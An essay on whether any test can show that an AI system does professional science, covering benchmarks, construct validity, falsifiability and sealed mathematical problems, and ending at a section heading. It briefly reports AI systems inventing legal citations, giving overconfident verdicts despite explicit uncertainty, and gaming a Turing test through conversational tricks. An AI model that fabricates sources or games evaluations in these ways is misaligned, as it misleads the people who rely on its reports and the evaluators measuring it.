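# Can any test show that an AI system does professional science?

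## What is in dispute and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft research papers, run simulations, search genetic databases and prove theorems. People disagree about whether any of this is the work of a professional scientist and whether a test could settle the question. The answer already affects funding. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that major funding bodies are directing resources toward autonomous AI researchers, and test scores serve as evidence of near-human scientific ability.

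A typical exchange began in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two new models. Its president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists had told the company that these models produced "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, discussed the claim two months later. Its author had found no case of a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces more of it) making a new conceptual discovery. The author would count an original prediction of an important phenomenon that a laboratory then confirmed or, better still, an idea that people could grasp in words and build on. But the author expected experts to argue for years over whether an idea was useful or even novel, and thought nobody would know afterwards how much of it came from the model and how much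 from the researcher who prompted it.

People who say that AI does professional science must be able to name a failure that would change their minds. This is difficult because a newer model or a better prompt might soon succeed where the last one failed. People who deny the claim must name a success that would change theirs, and accept it if it happens. Neither side can give a useful answer until both agree on what scientists do and which claim about AI they are disputing.

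### What the job consists of

Professional science work is what an employer pays a qualified scientist to do: choose or accept a question, plan and run the work, judge the result and take responsibility for it. Suppose a computational chemist published a paper last year predicting, from simulation alone, that a certain solid compound conducts lithium ions well enough to replace the liquid in a battery. Now she wants to follow it up.

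She has to choose a question. She could look for better conductors in the same chemical family, ask whether the compound stays stable in contact with an electrode, or ask whether a factory could make it. Bisht and colleagues, whose running example is solid battery materials, note that existing software can search for materials with any property a chemist specifies. She still has to judge which property is holding the field back, and that judgement depends partly on what her collaborators have the equipment to measure. A junior researcher might get the question from a supervisor but would still have to decide whether it made sense.

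Next she plans the calculations. She picks an approximation for the behaviour of the electrons, chooses well-understood materials to run for comparison, and decides what result would show that last year's paper was wrong. Then she runs the calculations, and some of them crash.

When her simulation predicts a high conductivity, she follows Bisht and colleagues' account of good practice and makes some checks before sending the recipe to a laboratory. She checks whether the number is an artefact of the simulation's assumptions, and whether a real sample, made of many small crystals, would slow the ions at every boundary between them. If a laboratory later measures a much lower conductivity than she predicted, the compound may be poor, the sample may be contaminated, or her model of how ions move may be wrong. That last possibility could be the most interesting thing in the project, and it might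 lead her to change her research question.

Finally, she is responsible for the result. Her name goes on the paper, she replies to referees, and she deals with the group that spends months trying to make the compound. Schaffner and Torgler argue in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that as machines make papers and code abundant, excellence depends more on choosing questions, recognising failure and making decisions that others can audit. On their account, the calculations in the middle of her project are the part becoming less scarce.

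### Four different claims

The sentence "AI does science" can carry at least four claims, and people slide between them.

The existence claim is that an AI has done a piece of scientific work at least once. One well-documented case establishes it.

The reliability claim is that an AI succeeds at a stated rate on a stated kind of scientific task. Testing it requires counting failures as well as successes. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set ten agent configurations to reproduce published findings in 93 tasks across 12 research areas. (An agent is an AI model that runs code or tools and reads the results in a loop until it judges the task done.) The best configuration fully reproduced about 14% of them, but scored 59% with credit for partial work. Because the rate depends so much on the scoring rule, anyone who quotes a rate needs to give the rule too.

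The autonomy claim is that an AI did the work with no more than a stated amount of human help. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a system may propose hypotheses, but people select among them and step in repeatedly. At Level 3, it picks and runs experiments within limits set by people. A Level 4 system sets its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, and a Level 5 system decides for itself which problems matter. King wants autonomy reported separately from reliability and importance, since a Level 3 system may discover something important while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work.

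The job claim is that an AI can fill a scientist's role over months, including choosing the questions. King believes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. That is a higher standard than the job claim requires, because many competent professionals are not first-rate, and many spend years on problems that someone else chose.

Evidence can establish the existence claim without testing the job claim. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that Claude agents had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had written one research brief, which asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours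 without human input and filed 19 reports for human review, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. During a side investigation, one agent reading raw DNA noticed a long run of evenly spaced repeats beside an unusual enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, trace that observation to the agent through its session transcripts, and laboratory tests showed that the virus's repeats are transcribed into distinct short RNAs. An AI has therefore, at least once, noticed a real and undescribed pattern in biological data. Nobody yet knows what the system does, but this narrow form of the existence claim does not depend on knowing its function.

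A single campaign can't establish a success rate. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". That description fits the database search, but Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. On King's scale, the agents' opening of new tasks for themselves looks like Level 4, while the project as a whole, with people reviewing the reports and running the experiments, looks more like Level 2. An autonomy claim is hard to assess until someone specifies where the work begins and ends. The campaign provides no evidence on the job claim, because people chose the enzyme family and decided that the repeats deserved laboratory time, and the whole search took less than a day.

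### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or metric, used to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ability a benchmark's designers want to measure from the tasks and the metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks in their review, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching.

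Exact matching is little use for marking a research plan, so testers write a rubric, a list of conditions that a person or another AI model uses to mark the work. A rubric for the chemist's follow-up might give one point for ruling out a simulation artefact and another for including a material of known conductivity. A plan that is better than the rubric's writer imagined might lose marks because it doesn't meet the listed conditions.

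Contamination means that a test's answers, or strong hints of them, appear in an AI's training data or in sources it can look up. Test designers have tried several remedies. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) combines private laboratory measurements with published datasets that seemed unlikely to be in training data. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) compares an agent's report with hidden laboratory records and adds closed-book probes to catch answers that a model remembers. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built virtual worlds with invented laws of nature, where facts about the real world don't help.

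Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim about ability that people use it to make. The idea comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that testers need it when they have no fully adequate measure of the quality they are testing for, and one of their examples of such a quality was the "ability to plan experiments". An employer who finds that a block-handling test predicts good work can use the scores without caring what they measure.

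The tester then has to argue from a pattern of evidence. Scores should correlate with other things the ability would affect, and rival explanations should fail. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that seems to measure anxiety but might measure academic ambition. If scores barely correlate with career aims, the ambition explanation looks weak. For an AI that does well on a test of experiment planning, the obvious rival explanations are contamination and skill with the test's format. Narrow sampling is another risk. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses convenient numbers because it bans calculators, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 53% of the benchmark articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

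A test can become more reliable than the judgements first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which began as a substitute for judging temperature by touch and became more reliable than touch. A test of scientific ability could in principle become more reliable than expert opinion in the same way, but it would need a comparable record of agreement with other evidence.

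Ecological validity is the degree to which test tasks resemble the real work. (The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the phrase for something narrower, the correlation between a sensory cue and an object in the world, as *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* recounts.) Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Their sample stops at 2024 and covers language models in general, but newer work on science benchmarks makes similar criticisms. *SciWorkBench* (2026) criticises most of them for using artificial tasks that remove messy data and uncertain choices of analysis. *InquiTree* (2026) adds that benchmarks which run an agent's code usually give it the scientific goal, which a chemist would first have to choose. Both teams offer competing benchmarks, but the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly finds that most benchmarks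 reward completing a task or giving one accurate answer.

A test can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on the other. ARIA's invented worlds don't resemble a laboratory, but they may measure reasoning better than a realistic task whose answer is on the web.

### The state of AI in December 2026

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond his own command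 of some of the mathematics, according to the summary of his account in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day, by the count in The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Laboratory results are fewer and involve more human help. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case in which the company's Co-Scientist agent took two days to arrive at an explanation of how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, which a London laboratory had already spent most of a decade reaching and testing. Bisht and colleagues attribute the difference between fields to how hard it is to find out that one is wrong, since a proof checker responds within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months and produce a result that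 itself needs interpreting.

### Three views

There are three main views in this dispute. The first is that good enough work proves an AI does professional science, and that a fair test exists but sceptics change it whenever an AI passes. The second is that no result could refute the claims as they are usually stated. The third is that correct results alone do not make a scientist. An essay at Social Science Space defends this third view, arguing that researchers create knowledge together through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards.

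## The view that good enough work is proof enough

The case for judging a machine by its work goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

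The conversation is typed, so the machine's body doesn't matter, and the interrogator can raise almost any subject, from chess to poetry. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose, because it thought so differently from a person. But he said nobody need worry about that possibility if a machine did play the game well. Success therefore counts in the machine's favour, but a machine that fails to pass for a person might still be thinking.

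Turing's replies to his critics have lasted better than the game itself, which turned out to be too easy to tell us much about science. He predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In March 2025, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, researchers there found that people took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time. Passing for human in this game is still far from running a research project.

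### "It will never do X"

Some critics granted everything that machines had done so far but insisted that no machine would ever do some further thing, X. Turing listed examples of X, including learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new". He thought the critics were generalising from the machines they had met, which had tiny memories and each served one purpose. Anyone who concluded from the chatbots of 2023 that no AI would ever prove a major theorem made the same mistake. Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do X rarely persuaded critics, because they then thought the method too lowly to count.

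This reply shows only that the critics had poor grounds for saying "never". Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. The reply also doesn't answer a more careful sceptic, who specifies X in advance and says that today's systems haven't yet done it.

Turing gave more attention to an objection from Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. People who say that language models merely recombine their training data make a similar objection. Turing answered that Lovelace was describing what her evidence supported, and had not shown that no machine could originate anything. He then asked who could be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught or follow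 from well-known principles. A definition of originality strict enough to exclude every machine might also exclude most published science.

Turing also rejected the idea that anyone who knows the premises already knows everything that follows from them. If that were true, working out consequences would have no merit, and mathematicians would originate nothing. Finally, he proposed building machines that learn, and expected their teachers to know little about what went on inside them. Language models fit that description. The Claude agent that noticed the repeats in viral DNA did so without being told to look for them.

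### Three tiers of evidence

The best-known recent version of the case is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence, meaning abilities across many domains and strong performance within them. They offer no decisive test. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people infer understanding in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, where evidence accumulates even though no single test is conclusive. They want to treat machines the same way.

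Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. A student who gets one question right may have guessed. If she answers a hundred unfamiliar questions in several subjects and can defend her answers, understanding becomes a much better explanation than guessing or memorising.

Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in the essay, each more demanding than the one before:

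| Tier | What a system has to show |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several domains, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two. Professional science belongs in the expert tier, since most working scientists never make a revolutionary breakthrough and keep their jobs anyway. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is hard to place anywhere but the top tier, although a mathematician steered the project.)

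But most of the achievements listed for the expert tier are like solving an olympiad problem, where somebody else sets the problem, knows that it has a solution, and can mark the answer the same day. The battery chemist has to find her own problem, and nobody can tell her that day whether she got it right. A system could do everything in the middle row of the table, and its owners could still be unsure whether it could do her job for a year.

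Chen and colleagues accept that present models don't form their own goals or start work unprompted, but argue that intelligence doesn't require it. They compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. That seems right about intelligence. Such an oracle would be very useful to a chemistry department, but somebody would still have to think of the questions. So the essay lends some support to the claim that an AI can do expert-level scientific work, but it gives no success rate for any kind of research and leaves open whether an AI can do a scientist's job.

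Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a philosophical survey of AI in research, describes a similar division of labour. It concludes that AI has become a significant participant in discovery and that the human role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Many heads of laboratories could describe their own work that way. On this view, the AI does the work of a capable junior colleague, which is professional work but only part of what the profession involves.

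The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence raises a different difficulty because it consists of many intertwined abilities, so the answer to the essay's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Anyone interested in science can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about particular parts of a scientist's job.

### The argument from equal treatment

Chen and colleagues' remark about how people judge one another suggests an argument about scientists in particular:

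1. Universities, journals and employers certify a human scientist by examining work, reviewing papers and looking at a record on the job.
2. None of them asks for proof of inner understanding beyond what that evidence provides.
3. Evidence that is good enough for one candidate is good enough for another, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
4. So anyone who demands more from a machine has to say what the difference is.

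The first two steps describe ordinary practice fairly well. The British framework for doctorates, which UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research* quotes, requires a candidate to have created and interpreted new knowledge "of a quality to satisfy peer review". Examiners also question the candidate in an oral examination called a viva, and judge from the answers whether the candidate understands the thesis.

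Turing used the viva for this purpose. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine why it had chosen "a summer's day" over "a spring day", and the machine replying that the alternative wouldn't scan. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine as a simple contrivance if its answers stayed that good. If Jefferson's standard were taken to its extreme, none of us could credit anyone else with thinking. Turing wrote that people avoid this through a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

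Holding AI to the same standards as human scientists spares it special scrutiny, but it also requires AI's supporters to provide the usual evidence. No university would give someone a permanent chair just for an olympiad medal and one brilliant result. It would want to see what else the candidate had tried, how often it had worked, and whether colleagues could rely on the findings.

### Does the same evidence mean the same thing?

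The argument is weakest at step 3. A three-hour chemistry exam covers a tiny part of chemistry, but examiners trust it because people who do well on it can usually do many things it leaves out. Whether that is also true of machines is an empirical question.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody should assume it. Test designers calibrate an exam on a particular population, and its scores may lose their meaning outside that population, as they would if someone gave a university entrance test to small children. The condition that has to hold is measurement invariance. Write X for the score on a question, ξ for the underlying ability and g for the group that the candidate belongs to. The test is invariant if

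F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, candidates of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from. A simple model of a score is X = α + λξ + ε. Here α is a baseline, λ measures how strongly the question reflects the ability, and ε is noise. Suppose a language model has absorbed thousands of past papers. Its baseline α may be much higher than a student's, so it can match her mark with less of the ability that the examiners care about.

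There are signs that this happens. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that exams for humans tacitly assume the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. She describes a test in which researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to simple arithmetic problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. Every model they tried did substantially worse. Newer models may well ignore such details, but a schoolteacher would never have thought to check for this weakness. Sühr and colleagues give an example from law, where AI systems have taken the bar exam and a Wyoming court later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. Someone who had passed the bar exam unaided would be very unlikely to invent a precedent by accident.

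A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, adds that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to the models learning from written judgments, which omit many of the real grounds for a decision. Scientific papers have similar gaps, since they rarely mention which compounds a group gave up on or why.

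Mitchell goes further and says that an AI system's skill at one task doesn't predict its skill at similar tasks, though in people it often does. Stated that strongly, the claim conflicts with the data. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) summarises a study in which Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. So a model that beats its rivals on one test will probably beat them on the others.

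These correlations support the argument from equal treatment less than they seem to. They compare models with each other, but the argument holds only if a model that equals a chemist in the exam also equals her at planning experiments. If every model were better at exams than at planning by the same large margin, the two scores would correlate perfectly across models, but the exam would still greatly overstate how well any of them could plan.

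It is also unclear what the common factor is. Sühr and colleagues suggest that it may largely reflect a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one ability should agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities. When scores on nearly all tests rise together, it is hard to show that a science benchmark measures science in particular. *One Capability or Many?* analysed 421 model configurations and found that two reasonable ways of validating benchmarks of economic work, one structural and one predictive, gave conflicting results.

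### Does it matter where the answer came from?

Other critics say the relevant difference is how a machine produces its answers. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that an answer's origin is part of the evidence. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that people have spent years making convincing fakes.

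That advice is sound for exams, where contamination gives a model something like a small look-up table, but it has less force for research. Maudlin can suppose that a table contains every good answer, but nobody could have put in the answer to a question that was still open when the table was built. If an AI's new result survives checking, copying no longer plausibly explains it.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. He argues that engineers built the models and know how they work, by statistical prediction of the next piece of text, and that this explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it found a particular proof, and a complete account of a chemist's neurons wouldn't disqualify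 her as a chemist.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects inference to the best explanation altogether. He argues that computers simulate intelligence by design, just as stage magicians simulate magic, and that no performance, however good, could make the simulation real. He compares Chen and colleagues' definition to that of a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and so can't tell it from pyrite. Feser may be right about minds, but in much scientific work the distinction makes no difference to the product. For example, a simulated proof that passes a proof checker is a proof. His objection therefore bears on whether an AI understands its work or deserves the title of scientist, but the work could still be good.

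### Benchmarks and general ability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Chen and colleagues on different grounds in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the *Nature* essay replaces that meaning with success on benchmarks. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and companies can train for them. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, but psychologists did not conclude that pigeons could reason flexibly.

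Their evidence most relevant to science comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. The chemist who has just simulated a surprisingly high conductivity needs that reluctance more than almost any other skill, and a score based on final answers would not show that it was missing.

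Other parts of their case are weaker now. In February 2026 they could discount AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on questions more obscure than deep. The charge of obscurity doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but by September Claude agents had run the enzyme search for most of a day unaided. Their point that AI depends on people to formulate tasks and evaluate results has held up better, since people did both in the enzyme project.

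Chen and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Their case rests on many kinds of evidence together, and the explanation for Eugene Goostman's success doesn't explain success in olympiad mathematics. People also have false memories and biases, and are still intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) strengthen this last point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to combine strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar patterns, so one bizarre error doesn't disprove an AI's broad ability, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't disprove a person's. But for the same reason, they conclude that a high score on a narrow range of tasks, such as an IQ test, is no evidence of a humanlike range of abilities.

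The reply is weaker on process. Chen and colleagues can fairly say that intelligence needn't work the way a human brain does, but an employer still has a practical reason to care how it works, because two processes that have agreed on every case so far may differ on the next. The obvious remedy is to try more cases and make them more like the job. Suppose an AI had carried out fifty follow-up projects in battery chemistry, with every failure counted and laboratories measuring the compounds it recommended. Someone who wanted to give it another project would hardly need its exam results, and the problem of measurement invariance would mostly disappear, because the evidence would come from the work itself.

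## The charge that a claimed capability cannot be tested

If an AI ran those fifty battery projects and nearly all of them failed, its makers could say that somebody should have prompted it differently, or that next year's model will succeed. If most of them succeeded, a sceptic could say that the AI still had no real understanding of chemistry. Each side would accuse the other, perhaps fairly, of holding a belief that no result could disprove.

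### What a single case can settle

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement has to rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) compares universal and existential statements. One white raven would refute the universal statement "All ravens are black," but no number of black ravens would prove it, because nobody can search the whole world. For the same reason, a failed search can't refute the existential statement "There are white ravens," although finding one would prove it.

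"Some AI, prompted somehow, can do science" is an existential claim, while the sceptic's claim, "No AI can do science", is universal. One good case would confirm the existential claim and refute the universal one, but no number of failures could refute the existential claim or prove the universal one. By Popper's standard of falsifiability, the sceptic's claim is therefore more scientific, as long as the sceptic would accept a counterexample. It has the same form as the law of conservation of energy, which Popper restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine".

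The weakness in the optimist's claim is the word "somehow". Popper later invented a theory with the same weakness, which a member of an online forum quotes in full in Pelle's *Karl Popper* (2019). According to the theory, a certain sequence of Latin couplets will make the Devil appear if someone pronounces it in the right manner at the right time and place. However many couplets people try, there are always more. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since people often do find a prompt that turns a failure into a success. Looking for a better prompt is sensible research, but someone who would keep looking whatever happened isn't testing the claim.

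Popper accepted that physics contains existential claims, and he explained how they become testable. The periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but on his account every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Chemists then knew what to look for and found hafnium.

### Filling in the blanks

A claim about AI becomes testable in the same way, by being made more specific. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) proposes an "AI Capability Conjecture" that uses the word "some" eight times. It states, in part, that some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks with some rate of success. Replacing each "some" with specifics gives a different conjecture depending on the specifics chosen, and according to the paper, most of the public debate about AI and mathematics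 has been about which versions are true.

The blanks that matter most are the system, the task, the budget and the pass mark. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where q is a question drawn from a stated range of questions, p is a prompt drawn from a stated range of prompts, m is the score, E is the average over both, and τ is the pass mark. Because the average runs over many prompts, one lucky prompt can't establish the capability and one clumsy prompt can't refute it. The same paper separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which a model would need more training to acquire. An optimist who says that a capability is latent should at some point produce the prompt.

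The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is sensible to distinguish failing from not trying, because a model that refuses a request or misreads it hasn't shown that it couldn't do the task. But unless the tester says beforehand what counts as trying, people can excuse any failure by saying that the model didn't try.

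The budget causes similar arguments. When researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models broke down on hard puzzles, critics replied that the models had run out of room to write the answer, and VentureBeat quotes one of them blaming "Token limits, not logic". (Tokens are the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes.) The critics could not have made that reply if both sides had agreed on the limit first. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes the budget in its definition, under which a model can do a task if its chance of success within a fixed amount of computing exceeds a stated threshold. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude lucky guesses.

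A single failure is weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail one item because the wording was ambiguous or because the marking software misread its answer. The test therefore needs enough cases, and a simple calculation shows roughly how many. Suppose a company claims that a named model, with a fixed prompt and $5,000 of computing per project, completes at least half of all follow-up projects in battery chemistry to a standard that independent referees accept. A sceptic claims that it completes at most one in ten. A third party picks ten unrelated projects at random. The chance of one success or none is at most about 1% if the company is right, and the chance of four or more is at most about 1% if the sceptic is right. Two or three successes would not rule out either claim, and the two sides would have to pay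 for more projects.

Either side could still refuse to accept a test's result. Popper listed the usual ways to do this, including adding a special assumption, changing a definition and doubting the experimenter. These moves are logically permissible, and sometimes the experimenter was careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his remedy, which was to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Both sides would also need to agree on when anyone may fairly revise the test.

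### The refutability gap

Companies and their scientific collaborators seldom make claims that precise. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that reports of language models deriving new science fail Popper's test altogether, because outsiders lack what they would need to refute them. He describes four pitfalls.

One objection is that nobody outside an AI company can verify that its model's finding is new. Companies train their models on vast collections of private data that the public has no tools to search. Even someone with access might miss the finding if it appeared in another language or a different formulation.

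Companies also keep updating their models, so the original team might be unable to repeat its own experiment even with a complete transcript.

Reports of discoveries generally leave out the transcripts, so readers can't tell how much of the discovery came from the model and how much from the scientists' prompts. Even the transcript of one chat may not be enough, since many models carry over summaries from earlier conversations.

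Finally, reports omit failures and comparisons. A reader who sees three successes doesn't know whether the model made five attempts or five thousand. The reader also doesn't know what the same researchers would have achieved with the same resources and no AI, and so can't assess claims that AI has sped up research.

Mossel applies this to a study in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AlphaEvolve, an agent built on a language model, on 67 mathematical problems. He praises the choice of real research problems and the limit on time. But many of the problems had known solutions or partial results in the literature, and with a large team working at once, one person's insight might have leaked into another's session. The study also didn't report the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing cost.

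His remedy is to require that four things be public before anyone treats an AI's discovery as scientifically valid: the code that trained the model, the full training data in searchable form, the model itself (its architecture and the numerical weights it learned), and a complete log of the prompts and responses.

Much of this is good advice, but Mossel confuses two different requirements. Popper asked what a statement rules out. "This result is new" rules out an earlier publication of the result, so a single old paper containing it would refute the claim. Nobody can prove the claim, since, as King notes, failing to find a paper doesn't establish that no such paper exists. But Popper's standard doesn't require proof, so a claim of novelty meets it. Mossel's real complaint is the practical one that the company has blocked access to one of the places where a refutation might be found.

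His own examples show that outsiders can often challenge a claimed capability without the training data, by examining the results or running a new test. In 2022 DeepMind reported that its AlphaTensor system had discovered superhuman methods for multiplying matrices, and Kauers and Moosbauer then showed that standard search techniques could find some of them. In 2023 a study announced that the GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Chemists who examined them judged that a significant portion were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Other researchers changed the names and numbers in GSM8K's word problems, and models' scores fell sharply.

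No human scientist could meet the demand for details of training. The battery chemist can't supply a searchable index of everything she has read and heard, or the procedure by which her brain learned from it, and journals still publish her work. Unconscious copying is a more serious worry for a language model, because it may have absorbed a large part of the literature, while she can't have read most of it. That justifies looking harder for earlier sources, but it doesn't make the model's result invalid. The demand for a transcript is much easier to defend, since laboratories already expect scientists to keep notebooks. Mathematicians can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Anthropic trained Claude, but they would need the full log to judge how much Alpöge contributed.

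### What a sealed problem can do

Another way to deal with hidden training data is to ask questions whose answers have never been public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical research. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the questions with AI.

This resolved most of the worry about copying but not the other problems. The Harvard Mathematics Department recounts that some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that the organisers sometimes couldn't tell how much the AI had done without guidance from mathematicians. The rules forbade human mathematical input, but nobody enforced them. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a journalist named Howlett, who reported that several entries seemed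 to come from week-long dialogues.

For the next round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call publicly available models) from academic teams. Anonymous specialists refereed every answer. According to The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, they graded answers as a journal would, from flawless through minor and major revisions to rejection, and marked them down for inadequate citations as well as mathematical errors. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which would have disproved a prediction that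 no system would solve more than one in ten.

The second round avoided several of Mossel's pitfalls without any company opening its training data. The answers were unpublished, the organisers knew what had gone into each system, and the failures were shown alongside the successes. Companies could still change their models afterwards, and the same ten problems can't be kept secret a second time, but a new batch can test a new model. The round also included no comparison with mathematicians working without AI. That would be a serious gap in a study of whether AI speeds up research, but it matters much less in a test of whether a system can prove a given kind of theorem.

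Ten problems that mathematicians chose to contribute are not a random sample of mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on conjectures drawn at random from a collection of human mathematicians' conjectures. This makes it harder to publicise only the successes.

### Understanding and taste

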